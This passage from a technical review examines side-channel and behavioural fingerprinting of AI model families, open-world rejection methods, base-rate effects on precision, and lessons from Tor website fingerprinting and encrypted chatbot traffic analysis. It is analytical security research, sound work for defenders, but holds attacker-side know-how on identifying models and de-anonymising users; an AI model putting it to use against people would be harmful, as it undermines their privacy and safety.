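Adding the unknown class lowered accuracy slightly at the HDMI port, from 94.25% to 93.75%, but raised it from 56.77% to 98.85% at the USB port. The extra class makes the task harder, so the USB improvement is hard to explain. If the classifier rejected every unknown trace and did no better than before on the known ones, unknown traces would have to make up about 97% of the test to raise accuracy that far. The score may instead leave out traces that fell below the threshold, but the paper doesn't mention this.

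Without the unknown class, the USB classifier scored 72.1% on unseen variants but only 56.8% on models from its training data, which is equally puzzling. Until someone explains these figures, the USB results are not good evidence about unknown models. The HDMI result needs a separate score for the unknown traces.

### Ways to let a classifier decline

The threshold in *FLINT* is the simplest remedy. The attacker runs the classifier on labeled traces set aside for this purpose and places the threshold just below the top 90% of confidence scores, so that about 90% of future traces from known families should pass. This is convenient because it requires no traces from unknown families, but without them the attacker can't tell how many such traces will also pass.

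To train a background class, the attacker collects traces from many workloads outside the families of interest and trains the classifier to label them all "Others". *FLINT* instead uses "Others" only to mean that the confidence was too low. How well a background class works depends on how well its examples cover the workloads the attacker will encounter. It could work well for non-AI programs on a device that runs a limited set of software. It is less promising for unknown families, because the examples can't include families that haven't been released yet.

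When a study uses an "Others" background class, the workloads in that class should differ between the training and test data. Otherwise the test is still closed-world, with "Others" as one more known class.

Non-AI programs may be easier to filter out than unknown families. An attacker could first apply a coarse filter like Gargiulo and Kulp's, which separates AI from non-AI work, and use the family classifier only on the traces that pass. This would still fail on an unknown family, because the filter would correctly recognize it as AI and pass it to the classifier.

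Distance-based rejection keeps the information that softmax discards. The attacker trains a network to turn each trace into a short list of numbers, called a signature, so that traces from the same family have similar signatures. They store typical signatures for every known family. When a new trace arrives, they measure the distance from its signature to each stored one and decline to name a family if even the nearest is too far away.

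*LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a system of this type for language models, though it uses the models' answers to carefully chosen questions instead of a side channel. Its closed-world classifier chose among 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy after as few as eight questions. The open-world version produces signatures and matches them against a database, so an attacker can add a new model by storing its signature, without retraining the classifier. However, the network has learned to separate only the models in its training data, so it may give an unfamiliar model a signature close to that of a familiar model.

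OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in 2016, adds a distance check to an ordinary neural-network classifier. It works roughly as follows:

1. For each known family, average the raw scores of the training traces that the classifier got right. This gives the family's typical pattern of scores.
2. Measure how far those traces lie from the average and fit a curve to the largest distances. The curve turns any distance into the probability that a trace lies too far out to belong to the family.
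3. For a new trace, multiply each family's raw score by one minus this probability, and add the part removed to a new score for "unknown".
4. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the one for "unknown".

Take a trace with raw scores of 5 for ResNet, 2 for DenseNet and 1 for VGG. Ordinary softmax gives ResNet 94%. Now suppose the trace lies far from all three families, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95 and 1 that it doesn't belong. The scores shrink to 0.5, 0.1 and 0, the unknown score becomes 7.4, and "unknown" gets over 99%. For a typical ResNet trace, the probabilities might be 0.05, 0.9 and 0.95. ResNet would then keep 4.75, the unknown score would be 3, and ResNet would win with 84%. (The real method also corrects the highest-ranked labels more strongly than the rest.)

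None of the side-channel studies above tried OpenMax, so how well it works on memory or power traces is unknown. Shuvo and colleagues concluded from their results that reliable rejection would need specialized open-set methods.

Even when a rejection method works, a rejected trace may come from a known model family. When Shuvo and colleagues tested a defense that padded a convolutional network's updates to 5 MB, the attack rejected a third of the traces and misidentified the rest. The network belonged to a known family, but its padded updates no longer resembled that family's.

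### What declining costs

A stricter rule rejects more unknown models but also more known ones. This trade-off is easy to calculate for *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026), which identifies the language model behind an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks online. It uses the agent's behavior, not a physical side channel.

When the agent visits an online service, the service asks it multiple-choice questions that have no right answer and compares its choices with those of known models. When asked to choose an African animal, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 picked the elephant 18 times out of 20, while GPT-5.6 Luna always picked the giraffe. With ten questions, the method identified 25 models from 10 families with 99.0% average accuracy. That figure covers only models whose preferences the service has already recorded. Yan and colleagues evaluate the detection of unknown models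 separately.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a known model gives its usual answer to each question 90% of the time, and an unknown model happens to give that same answer 30% of the time. The service names a model only if enough of the ten answers match. An unknown model has 25 chances to match, one for each candidate.

| Matches required out of 10 | Known models that pass | Unknown models wrongly named, at most |
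|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | 26% |
| 8 | 93% | 4% |
| 9 | 74% | 0.4% |

The service can ease this trade-off by asking more questions. With 20 questions and 14 required matches, 99.8% of known models pass and the service wrongly names at most 0.7% of unknown ones. It would wrongly name close relatives of known models more often, because they would share more than 30% of the known models' answers.

Someone who can only watch a side channel has less of this option. Each new question gives the service fresh evidence, while recording a network's memory use 20 times mostly gives the same shape. Repetition averages out random noise, but an unknown network that happens to resemble a ResNet will resemble one in every recording. Combining different readings, such as memory, power and timing, would be closer to asking different questions.

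A classifier can reject every unknown trace by rejecting everything, so a study should report both the share of unknown traces the classifier rejects and the share of known traces it accepts. The remaining false acceptances matter more when unknown workloads are common.

### Do the lists cover what people run?

Patwari and colleagues defend the known-family assumption by noting that developers reuse published designs from public code repositories and NVIDIA's collection of community projects for Jetson boards. A core assumption of Arefin and Serwadda's attack is that practitioners choose from a few well-known architectures and use them whole or with slight changes. Training a good model from scratch is expensive, and developers who adapt a published model usually keep most of its architecture, so thousands of adapted models can belong to one family. But neither paper measures how common reuse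 is.

Download counts from model libraries could provide some evidence of which families are in use, but they don't measure how many devices run a model. An automated test may download the same model every night, and a manufacturer may download a model once and install it on a million cameras. Private models don't appear in the counts. It is sensible to put a popular family on the list, but its share of downloads is not the probability that a particular victim uses it.

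The model lists in these studies give a rough idea of how fast such a list goes out of date. Arefin and Serwadda tested ten families in 2021 and ten in 2024, and only six appear on both lists. A classifier trained on the first list would have had no label for ConvNeXt, EfficientNet, MobileNet or RegNet. Some of the difference reflects a switch from PyTorch's collection of models to TensorFlow's. Only ConvNeXt was newer than the first study, and the other three families already existed but were not on the first list.

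Language models change faster. In 2024, Pasquini and colleagues examined models including Falcon-40B, Gemma-7B and Phi-3. Two years later, Yan and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.6. A new version can still belong to a known family. If a developer adds more layers of the same type, the new model is an unseen variant of that family. If the developer switches to a mixture-of-experts design, the new model may look like an unknown family in a power trace, even if it keeps the old name.

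An attacker can add public models to the list as they appear. At the Jetson study's rate, a new family takes 400 traces of at least eight seconds each, or about an hour of recording. The known-family assumption is therefore fairly safe when the target is a camera that runs a published model and is rarely updated. It is much weaker when the target is a company that designs its own models and keeps them private, and such a company probably has the most to lose if someone identifies its architecture.

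Against that company, the attacker can at best identify the public family most similar to the company's model. One result suggests that this may not help much. DenseNet and ResNet both use shortcut connections between layers, and their memory traces look alike on the Xavier NX. When Patwari and colleagues built adversarial images on ResNets, the images lowered a DenseNet's accuracy only to 61%. Images built on two mixed sets of models, neither containing a DenseNet, lowered it to 58% and 64%, so for this attack, choosing the similar family was no better than choosing a mixture.

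## Turning accuracy into the chance that an identification is right

An attacker whose classifier returns the label "transformer" needs to know the probability that the label is right, which is called precision. Precision depends partly on the base rate, the share of the attacker's traces that come from workloads on the list, which is the same whatever classifier the attacker uses.

### The formula

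Suppose an attacker records 1,000 traces, 100 from known families and 900 from other workloads. In the open-world test by Shuvo and colleagues, the classifier accepted about 90% of known traces and 88.9% of unknown ones as belonging to a known family. At those rates, it would accept 90 of the 100 known traces and 800 of the 900 unknown ones, and so make 890 identifications. If it names the correct family for 90.9% of the accepted known traces, 82 of the 890 identifications are right, or about 9%.

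The general formula is

p = πac ÷ (πa + (1 − π)f)

where π is the base rate, a is the share of known traces that the classifier accepts, c is the share of those that it names correctly, and f is the false acceptance rate. The top of the fraction counts correct identifications and the bottom counts all of them. Wang (2018), in *Optimizing Precision for Open-World Website Fingerprinting*, derives the same quantity for websites, using the ratio of unknown to known traffic in place of π.

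The table applies the formula to four base rates. The value of c is a stand-in, because Shuvo and colleagues report macro F1 (0.909) rather than accuracy for the accepted known traces. The last column shows how low f would have to be for 90% precision.

| Share of traces from known families | Precision | f needed for 90% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 46% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
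| 1% | 0.9% | 0.009% |

In a closed world π is 1, so precision equals c. In an open world, this classifier's precision is almost exactly π times c, because it accepts known and unknown traces at nearly the same rate. The confidence threshold raises precision by less than half a percentage point at any of these base rates. The true precision may be somewhat higher, since some of the "unknown" traces may have come from new variants of known families.

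The last column comes from solving the formula for f:

f = πa(c ÷ target precision − 1) ÷ (1 − π)

With c at 0.909, a classifier that rejected every unknown trace would still have a precision of only 90.9%, so a target of 90% allows very few false acceptances, and no value of f would give 95%. If c were 0.95, the attacker could reach 90% precision with an f of 45%, 5% or 0.6% at the first three base rates, more than five times the figures in the table. The required f's strong sensitivity to c is another reason to treat these numbers as approximate.

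Researchers who detect network intrusions have faced the same problem for decades. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, reports that Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that detecting rare attacks requires a very low false alarm rate. Erbacher puts most machine-learning detectors at around one false alarm per hundred harmless events, with rare exceptions near one per thousand. Those rates come from a different task, but a fingerprinting attacker would need a rate of about one per thousand at a base rate of 10%.

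For public models, a reviewer can use downloads to make a rough estimate of the base rate. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that 2,875 of the 851,000 models it examined on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, accounted for 49.6% of downloads. If use were proportional to downloads, an attacker who profiled all 2,875 would have a base rate of about one half among machines running public models. The base rate would be higher if the attacker could also recognize unseen variants, and lower if some machines ran private models or no model at all.

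### When some families are much more common than others

The base rate treats all known families as one group, but their relative frequencies also matter. Shuvo and colleagues used equal numbers of convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers in their closed-world test, so that the score would reflect how separable the families are rather than how common each was in the data. That is a good reason for an equal split, but the resulting precision applies only where the three families are equally common.

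The published precision and recall figures imply that the classifier labeled about 9% of convolutional networks as transformers and about 4% as recurrent networks. The right-hand column below applies the same error rates to a hypothetical population that is 90% convolutional, 5% recurrent and 5% transformer.

| | Equal mix | 90% convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93% | 88% |
| Precision of "convolutional" | 92% | 99% |
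| Precision of "recurrent" | 96% | 60% |
| Precision of "transformer" | 91% | 36% |

Accuracy falls by only five points, but the label "transformer" goes from nearly always right to usually wrong. In 1,000 traces from the second population, the classifier correctly labels 46 of the 50 transformers but also mislabels about 84 of the 900 convolutional networks as transformers. The example is entirely closed-world, so a study can fully satisfy the known-family assumption and still give a misleading precision for a rare family.

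Averaging over families doesn't reveal the problem. *Posterior Re-calibration for Imbalanced Datasets* (2020) points out that class-averaged metrics implicitly assume equal frequencies, whatever mix the test contains. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026), Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues identified ten language models from encrypted traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy, which is the plain average of the ten recalls. That figure would stay the same if one model produced 99% of the traffic, though the precision for the other nine could be poor.

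Real frequencies are far from equal. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts 153.6 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026, against 71.2 million for the next eight major developers combined. If use followed downloads, an attacker choosing among those nine developers could always guess "Qwen" without measuring anything and be right 68% of the time. A new Qwen release that month may have inflated the gap.

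Other measures of use have a different leader. On OpenRouter, which passes requests to many hosted models, DeepSeek handled 31.1% of the open-model traffic that Lambert and Brand tracked in January 2026, and Xiaomi handled 27.2%. An attacker who targets hosted services should expect a different mix of models from one who targets machines where people install models themselves. The mix also differs on small devices. In *Robustness of on-device Models* (2021), 43 models taken from Android apps closely resembled public ones, and 21 of those matched two versions of MobileNet. In the Jetson Nano study, MobileNet was only one of eight equally common families.

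An attacker who knows the real mix of model families can adjust the classifier's scores to match it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) covers ways to adapt a trained classifier to new frequencies, and the simplest needs no new traces. The attacker multiplies each family's score by that family's real share, divides by its share of the training data, and then rescales the scores to add up to one.

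Suppose a classifier trained on an equal mix of architectures assigns a trace probabilities of 60% for transformer, 38% for convolutional and 2% for recurrent. Multiplying each probability by that architecture's share of the population above gives 0.60 × 0.05, 0.38 × 0.90 and 0.02 × 0.05. After rescaling, convolutional has 92% and transformer 8%, so the most likely architecture changes from transformer to convolutional.

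The unadjusted classifier is 88% accurate on that population, which is worse than always answering "convolutional". The adjusted classifier should be right at least 90% of the time if its scores are accurate. However, it needs a much clearer trace before it will identify a transformer, which is a drawback for an attacker looking for rare models. The adjustment corrects only for how common each family is. It assumes that each family's traces look the same in use as in training, so it doesn't account for new hardware or background programs.

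### Watching the same machine again

An attacker who doubts an identification can record another trace and check whether the classifier gives the same answer. How much this helps depends on why the classifier makes mistakes.

A hypothetical classifier accepts 90% of known traces and 10% of unknown ones, and never confuses one known family with another. At a base rate of 10%, its precision on a single trace is 50%. An attacker could instead name a family only when the classifier accepts three traces in a row from the same machine. If errors are independent, this happens for 0.9³, or 73%, of known workloads but only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of unknown ones, so precision rises to 99%.

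If the errors repeat, as they would for an unknown network that closely resembles a ResNet, extra traces leave precision at 50%. Real cases probably fall in between. Suppose half of the false acceptances come from workloads that are always accepted and the other half are random. If errors on known workloads are also random, precision after three traces is 62%, and more traces can't rule out the workloads that are always accepted.

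Even independent observations aren't enough if the classifier hardly separates known workloads from unknown ones. At the rates from the 5G test, it would accept 35% of known workloads and 31% of unknown ones ten times in a row. Shuvo and colleagues describe combining several five-minute windows from one device into a final answer, but their rejection results are for single windows.

Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, used data from real users to study a different kind of metadata, the choices made by routers. Routers are programs that send each request to either a cheap model or an expensive one, and many companies log the choice even when they don't log the text. Chen tested whether a series of these choices could distinguish people who often ask medical questions from people who never do. The measure was AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member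 of the first group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the second, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

After 20 requests the AUC was 0.71, below 0.75, the main target Chen had set in advance. It was 0.92 with a router that sorts requests by subject, though Chen calls this an upper estimate. Both results are exploratory because the AI-generated labels for medical requests failed a validity check. They suggest that 20 observations can still leave a lot of doubt when each one reveals little.

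Repetition can also make up for low recall. Wang notes that people return to the same websites, so an attacker who recognizes only some visits will eventually catch one. With 20% recall and independent misses, ten visits give an 89% chance of at least one detection. In model fingerprinting, misses are less likely to be independent.

### Precision at 10,000 to one

Few studies of AI side channels report precision at a low base rate. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) does so for a related task, in which a network eavesdropper tries to tell whether someone is asking a chatbot about a particular topic. The text is encrypted, but the eavesdropper can see the sizes and timing of the packets in the streamed reply.

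The target topic was the legality of money laundering. The researchers sent 100 phrasings of the question to each of 28 language models, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They held out 20 of the phrasings for testing. They then projected the results to a population with 10,000 other conversations for every one about money laundering. With a single target label there is no other known label to confuse it with, so c is 1 and the formula reduces to

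precision = recall ÷ (recall + 10,000 × f)

| Share of target conversations caught | Models with 100% precision | Precision for the other models |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 of 28 | 0.1% to 2.3% |
| 10% | 17 of 28 | 0.1% to 4.0% |
| 20% | 17 of 28 | 0.1% to 1.5% |
| 50% | 8 of 28 | 10.5% or less |

These are impressive results for an attacker who can tolerate missing most targets. They also show that a score from a nearly balanced test is a poor guide to performance on rare events. For GPT-4o mini as hosted by Microsoft, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall, was 93.4% in the nearly balanced test. At a projected ratio of 10,000 to one, its precision was 2.3% at 10% recall.

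The table has a strange gap between 10.5% and 100%, probably because of the size of the test. One false alarm among about 2,340 background conversations, a fifth of the Quora questions, is a rate of 0.043%. At 50% recall, the formula turns that rate into a precision of 10.5%, exactly the figure for four of the models. A single conversation can therefore account for the difference between 10.5% and 100%.

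A test of that size can produce no false alarms even if f is above zero. When there are fewer than ten false positives, Wang recommends reporting a lower bound on precision, calculated from a standard upper limit on the rate of a rare event. By this method, zero false alarms in 2,340 conversations is compatible with an f of up to 0.16%, and so with a precision as low as 1.2% at 20% recall. Even with no false alarms in all 11,716 background conversations, the lower bound on precision would be only about 6%. Demonstrating 90% precision at that recall would take about 1.7 million background conversations with no false alarms.

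The bound is a worst case, and the true precision may be far higher. But the data don't show whether the attack is excellent or nearly useless at this base rate. McDonald and Bar Or call the figures projections and recommend interpreting them conservatively. Microsoft's announcement of the work, *Whisper Leak* (2025), describes 100% precision as "no false alarms", though it adds a similar caveat.

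The figures also depend on the choice of background questions. A real eavesdropper would encounter questions about tax evasion or banking rules, and the replies to these may resemble the target's more than replies to random Quora questions do. The figures predate the defenses that OpenAI, Mistral, Microsoft and xAI deployed.

### Which number to look at

An attacker targeting one machine should set π to the probability, estimated before recording anything, that the machine runs something on the list. For a product whose maker has named the model family, π is close to 1, and closed-world results for that family are a fair guide. Precision matters less if the attacker can easily check a guess, for instance by trying adversarial images built for each likely family. The useful figure is then how often the right family is among the classifier's top two or three answers, which few fingerprinting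 studies report.

For an attacker who surveys many machines, the main measures are precision at the real base rate and recall. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends both for rare events, but warns that they mislead when the test contains too many of the rare cases. It also recommends discussing false positives in relation to the base rate, so that readers can see how much work these errors would cause. With the 5G classifier's error rates, a survey of 10,000 machines, 100 of them running known families, would return about 8,900 identifications. About 82 of these would be right, and the attacker could not tell which.

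A defender should start with recall for their own model, because that is their chance of being identified. Low precision in a survey protects them only while the attacker has no other reason to single them out. A leaked invoice or a job advertisement that mentions the model family can raise π from 1% to 90% for that company without any change to the classifier. Wang adds that even modest recall can do harm when precision is high, since a whistleblower who faces a 10% chance of exposure on each visit may decide not to visit.

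## What website fingerprinting found when its assumptions were tested

Researchers have tested closed-world assumptions longest in website fingerprinting, especially in attacks on Tor users. When they dropped one assumption at a time, accuracy often fell sharply. Later attacks regained much of the lost accuracy, but mainly when the attacker was trying to detect only a few sites.

### Perry's critique

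Mike Perry, a Tor developer, wrote the Tor Project's critique of these attacks in November 2013. His main concern was false accusations. If an attack wrongly flags 0.2% of page loads, a rate he considered typical of published results, it would flag 18% of innocent users at least once after each had loaded 100 different pages, and 86.5% after 1,000. The calculation counts only different pages, so people who mostly return to the same few would be less likely to be flagged.

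Perry also argued that an attacker gains little by watching someone for longer, because a page that resembles the target will resemble it on every visit. A single page can produce at least eight traffic patterns, depending on whether the browser has cached it, runs JavaScript and blocks ads.

Tao Wang, whose attack Perry had criticized, replied in the comments with an example in which 1,000 people are using Tor when an anonymous blog post appears. An attack that catches 95% of visits, with the same 0.2% error rate, would probably flag the author and about two other people. Wang thought one more observation would usually be enough to identify the author. Perry conceded that knowing the time of the post helps, but called this "a very narrow case". The case is less narrow for AI models, because an attacker who has already chosen one machine to study also starts with few candidates.

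### Dropping one assumption at a time

A year later, Juarez and colleagues measured the effect of several assumptions. They loaded the home pages of 100 of the most visited websites under one set of conditions and trained a classifier on 36 traces per page. They then tested it, without retraining, on traces recorded under different conditions, where random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

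| Change after training | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| A second page starts loading half a second after the first | 77.1% | 9.8% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 to 3.5.2.1 | 76.4% | 72.4% |
| Tor Browser 3.5 to 2.4.7 | 76.4% | 16.3% |
| Singapore to New York | 76.4% | 68.5% |
| Leuven, Belgium, to New York | 67.0% | 8.8% |

Old training data also reduced accuracy, which fell below 50% in less than ten days. Classifiers of several types had similar relative losses, so the cause wasn't a weakness in one of them.

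The attack did even worse with a second tab open than the reported accuracy suggests, because a guess counted as correct if it named either page. Delaying the second page by five seconds didn't improve accuracy, although it left about 30% of the first page's trace undisturbed.

Juarez and colleagues think location had an effect because the type of connection differed. The computers in Singapore and New York were in data centers owned by the same company, while the one in Leuven was on a university network. Distance doesn't explain the effect. A reviewer of a hardware study could similarly conclude that the names of two devices may not show how similar they are to a classifier.

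Some of these tests seem to have changed more than one variable. When the researchers trained on browser version 3.5.2.1 and tested on 2.4.7, accuracy was only 6.5%. But the paper's appendix lists the place, date and accuracy of each set of recordings, and the matching figures come from New York in late March and Leuven in early February. The 6.5% therefore probably reflects the different location and seven-week gap as well as the different browser version. The Leuven-to-New York test also appears to include a small version change.

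To test the assumption of known sites, Juarez and colleagues had the attacker look for four popular pages among more than 34,000 others. The classifier caught 80% of visits to the four pages and wrongly flagged 2.6% of other visits. If people visited all pages equally often, only 0.4% of its identifications would be right in a world of 30,000 pages. Using the browsing records of 80 people paid to do writing tasks in a simulated workplace, who visited the four home pages far more often than that, the figure rose to 53%. For four less popular pages it would be about 13%. (The paper prints 0.13%, but its own rates give 13%, so the percent sign is probably a slip.)

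The most realistic of these tests used pages that three of those people had actually visited. The classifier knew only the 100 popular sites and had to answer every time. Out of 400 guesses for each person, it got 38, 56 and 3 right. Letting it reject uncertain guesses cut the wrong guesses for the second person from 344 to 32, but it also cut the right ones from 56 to about 27.

### What better attacks recovered

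Deep learning largely eliminated the drop in accuracy on longer lists of sites, at least in a closed world. Rimmer, Preuveneers and colleagues (2017) identified over 96% of page loads with 100 sites and 94% with 900. The older attack in Cai and colleagues' figures had lost 33 percentage points of accuracy between 100 and 800 sites.

Rimmer and colleagues also report that the patterns their classifiers learned hold up much better when web pages change than the hand-chosen features used in earlier attacks. Shusterman, Kang and colleagues tested this independently in *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel*. They trained a classifier of the same type on Tor traffic, and its accuracy fell from 90.9% to 81.0% on traces recorded 36 days later. Juarez and colleagues saw a much larger drop within ten days, though they tested different sites in a different year.

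An attacker can also record new training traces. Juarez and colleagues calculated the work involved by multiplying the number of pages by the number of versions of each page and the number of traces per version. For 100 pages, with Perry's eight patterns as the versions and 36 traces of each, the attacker would need 28,800 page loads, repeated about every ten days because of how quickly their classifier lost accuracy. This would be inconvenient but feasible for a government.

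False alarms were harder to fix. *High Precision Open-World Website Fingerprinting* (Wang, 2020) tested seven attacks on 100 popular pages and 80,000 others. The best attack, a neural network called Deep Fingerprinting, caught 94% of visits to the 100 pages and wrongly flagged 0.5% of other visits. If half of all visits were to the 100 pages, its precision (the share of flagged visits it identified correctly) would be 99.5%. With 20 other visits for each visit to one of the 100 pages, precision was 86%, and with 1,000 it was 14%.

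Wang then added a rule for rejecting doubtful identifications. One version compares how well a trace matches the chosen page with how well it matches the three next-best pages, and rejects the identification if those pages match too well. This raised the precision of an older attack based on decision trees from 2.4% to at least 86% at 1,000 to one. Wang could give only a lower bound because the attack produced no false alarms on the 80,000 other pages. The rule also reduced the share of visits to listed pages that the attack caught from roughly 90% to about 38%.

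The ratio of 1,000 to one was reasonable. Wang collected browsing histories from four volunteers and found between 14 and 33 other visits for each visit to a popular site. For sites that some countries ban, the ratio ranged from 274 to 54,338, although the highest figure comes from a single visit.

Wang, disagreeing with Perry, argued that a billion pages are no harder to handle than 80,000 if people visit the listed pages at the same rate. To show this, Wang increased the number of other pages in the experiment from 100 to 80,000 while keeping the ratio of other visits to listed visits at 20 to one, and precision rose from 28% to 93%. The argument seems sound, but the experiment supports it less strongly than these figures suggest. The 93% is a lower bound, and such bounds are very loose for small tests. Even with no false alarms among 100 pages, the true false-alarm rate could be as high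 as 3.7%, so part of the rise may come from the larger test and not from a better classifier.

Similar pages remained difficult to tell apart. When Wang put 100 sensitive Wikipedia articles among 10,000 other Wikipedia pages, precision was 28% with 20 visits to other pages for each visit to a sensitive one, and under 1% with 1,000, even though the attack caught only a fifth of the sensitive visits. For AI models, the nearest equivalent is an unlisted network built from the same blocks as a listed one. A rejection test that uses only video encoders and spreadsheets as its unknown workloads would not reveal this problem.

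An attacker can also reduce false alarms by using information from outside the traffic. *Website Fingerprinting with Website Oracles* assumes that the attacker can find out whether anyone on Tor visited a given site at a given time, for example from domain-name lookups, server logs or online advertising auctions. If nobody did, the attacker discards the identification. For sites around the 10,000th most popular, this reduced false alarms to roughly one in a million traces, and to fewer for less popular sites. The attacker needs access to such records, which the paper argues are abundant.

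### Separating several tabs

Wang cites earlier work in which background traffic mattered only when there was a lot of it, as with a video or a large download. This is consistent with the 9.8% above, because a second page loading at the same time produces about as much traffic as the first.

The attacker's position matters at least as much. Tor sends data through a chain of three volunteer-run computers called relays, and Tor Browser normally uses a different chain for each site. An attacker who runs the first relay can therefore see the traffic from two tabs with different sites separately, while one who taps the user's internet connection sees only the combined traffic and has to separate it.

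Some attacks are now designed to handle traffic from several tabs at once. The attack by Rimmer and colleagues was over 96% accurate with one tab and 100 sites, but it ranks 20th on a closed-world benchmark with three tabs, where its listed precision is 11.67% for its top three guesses.

Researchers are still working on the problem. Lantern's bibliography *website fingerprint* includes *DEMUX*, a 2026 method for separating the traffic of several tabs, and *More Than Meets the Eye*, a 2026 attempt to make classifiers generalize better by altering their training traffic. It also lists *Improved Open-World Fingerprinting*, a 2025 study of streaming video. The study's full title describes a growing threat to privacy but adds that "realistic scenarios remain difficult", which is still a fair description of the field twelve years after Perry's post.

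### Tests on genuine Tor traffic

All the attacks so far learned from pages that researchers had loaded with automated browsers. Real traffic is hard to use because someone observing the first relay can identify the user but not the destination, and so can't label the traces. Cherubin, Jansen and Troncoso (2022) got around this in *Online Website Fingerprinting* by running an exit relay, the last of the three, where they could see which site a connection went to but not who was visiting.

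In one week in July 2020, the researchers observed 3.9 million traces from 671,149 websites. Their classifier turned each trace into a list of numbers and compared it with the average for each site on the attacker's list. After each guess, it used the true label to update the averages, so its training data never became stale.

Accuracy could exceed 95% when the attacker monitored five popular sites, but it was below 80% with 25 sites and below 60% with about 100. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants to monitor more than a few sites is unlikely to succeed.

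These averages hide large differences between sites. The researchers also tested a list of sites of varying popularity, 307 of which appeared in the traffic. The classifier missed more than three quarters of the visits to 262 of them, yet its average accuracy was around 55%, largely because it recognized one very common site almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that this "site" was Tor Browser checking for updates.

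They then compared training on genuine traffic with training on their own automated page loads. They measured performance by average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the easiest of ten randomly chosen sets of five sites, a classifier scored 0.52 when trained on genuine traffic and 0.03 when trained on automated page loads. Adding automated page loads to genuine traffic did not improve performance.

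The gap is large, but realism may not explain all of it. The classifier trained on genuine traffic had many more examples, because every site in the test received at least 100 genuine visits during the week, while the automated browser loaded each address only ten times. That classifier also kept learning throughout the week.

A real attacker would train at the exit but attack at the entry, where traffic timing differs slightly. Since testing this on real users would have been unsafe, the researchers tested it on their own page loads in a closed world.

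| Sites | Trained and tested at the exit | Trained at the exit, tested at the entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 65.1% |
| 750 | 52.2% | 34.1% |

So the results from genuine traffic, all measured at the exit, are probably somewhat too high. But Cherubin and colleagues limited what they stored in order to protect users, and a less scrupulous attacker could train a better classifier on a complete archive.

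For the same reason, other researchers couldn't reuse their data. Jansen, Wails and Johnson have since produced GTT23, the first data set of genuine Tor traces, which they describe in *A Measurement of Genuine Tor Traces for Realistic Website Fingerprinting* (2024).

### From network traffic to the processor

Shusterman and colleagues connect this research to hardware side channels with an attack that identifies websites from a processor's cache and needs no access to the network. The victim opens a web page containing the attacker's code, which fills the cache with its own data and repeatedly measures how long it takes to read that data back. Loading a site in another tab pushes some of the attacker's data out of the cache, so reading it takes longer.

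| Browser | Closed world, 100 sites | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome on Linux | 91.4% | 86.4% |
| Firefox on Linux | 80.0% | 87.4% |
| Tor Browser on Linux | 46.7% | 62.9% |

Accuracy is higher in the open world for two of the three browsers, which can happen even when a classifier gets worse at identifying sensitive sites. In the open-world test, the classifier only had to label the 5,000 added traces "non-sensitive". They make up a third of the test, so a classifier that always gave that answer would be right 33% of the time. If the Tor Browser classifier got all of them right, it would need to identify only 44% of the sensitive traces to reach 62.9% overall, which is less than in the closed world. Perry had noticed the same pattern in earlier studies of network traffic. Higher open-world accuracy is therefore not evidence that the known-sites assumption does no harm.

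The cache attack depends on different assumptions from attacks on network traffic. When Firefox kept copies of pages it had already loaded, a network attack's accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.6% because the browser fetched less from the network. The cache attack's accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 92.2%, because the processor still had to draw the page.

Shusterman and colleagues also tested a defense that keeps overwriting the entire cache. Without retraining, the classifier did no better than chance against it. After retraining with the defense on, the classifier identified 73% of sites in Firefox, down from 79% without the defense, but still did no better than chance in Tor Browser. Retraining can therefore recover nearly all of the accuracy lost to background activity or none of it, even on the same computer.

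All the training and test traces came from the same hardware configuration, and the researchers don't know how well a classifier would transfer to another. But they showed that code on a web page can determine the size of a computer's cache. The code worked on 15 machines and took less than 0.3 seconds, so an attacker could at least choose a classifier trained on a similar processor.

### How the assumptions correspond

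| Website fingerprinting | Model fingerprinting | How close the match is |
|---|---|---|
| The victim visits only listed sites | The model belongs to a profiled family | Close |
| One tab is open | One model runs with no other programs | Close if the reading covers the whole device. A reading tied to one program is more like a separate Tor chain |
| Same browser version | Same framework, driver and number format | Close |
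| Same network location | Same device, power mode and cooling | Loose. Network delays vary with every page load, while a new device changes every trace in a similar way |
| Recent training traces | Same release of the model and its software | Loose. Models change less often than pages |
| People visit only home pages | People run published variants on standard inputs | Close |
| The attacker can tell when a page starts loading | The recording includes the model being loaded | Close |

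The assumptions in the last two rows get less attention than the others, but both can easily fail. Juarez and colleagues found that more than half of the addresses people visited in the simulated workplace were not home pages. They also list five earlier studies that assume one page load can be separated from the next, and cite evidence that this is very hard on real traffic. A server that loads a model once and answers requests for weeks presents a similar difficulty.

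### Where the comparison breaks down

There are far fewer model families than websites. Published family classifiers usually choose among three to ten labels, about as many as worked well on genuine Tor traffic. However, Cherubin and colleagues' classifier also had to handle visits to hundreds of thousands of other sites, which is the hard part of the task. A closed-world study of five model families omits that part. A short list also doesn't help if the victim runs a private design, and there may be many of those.

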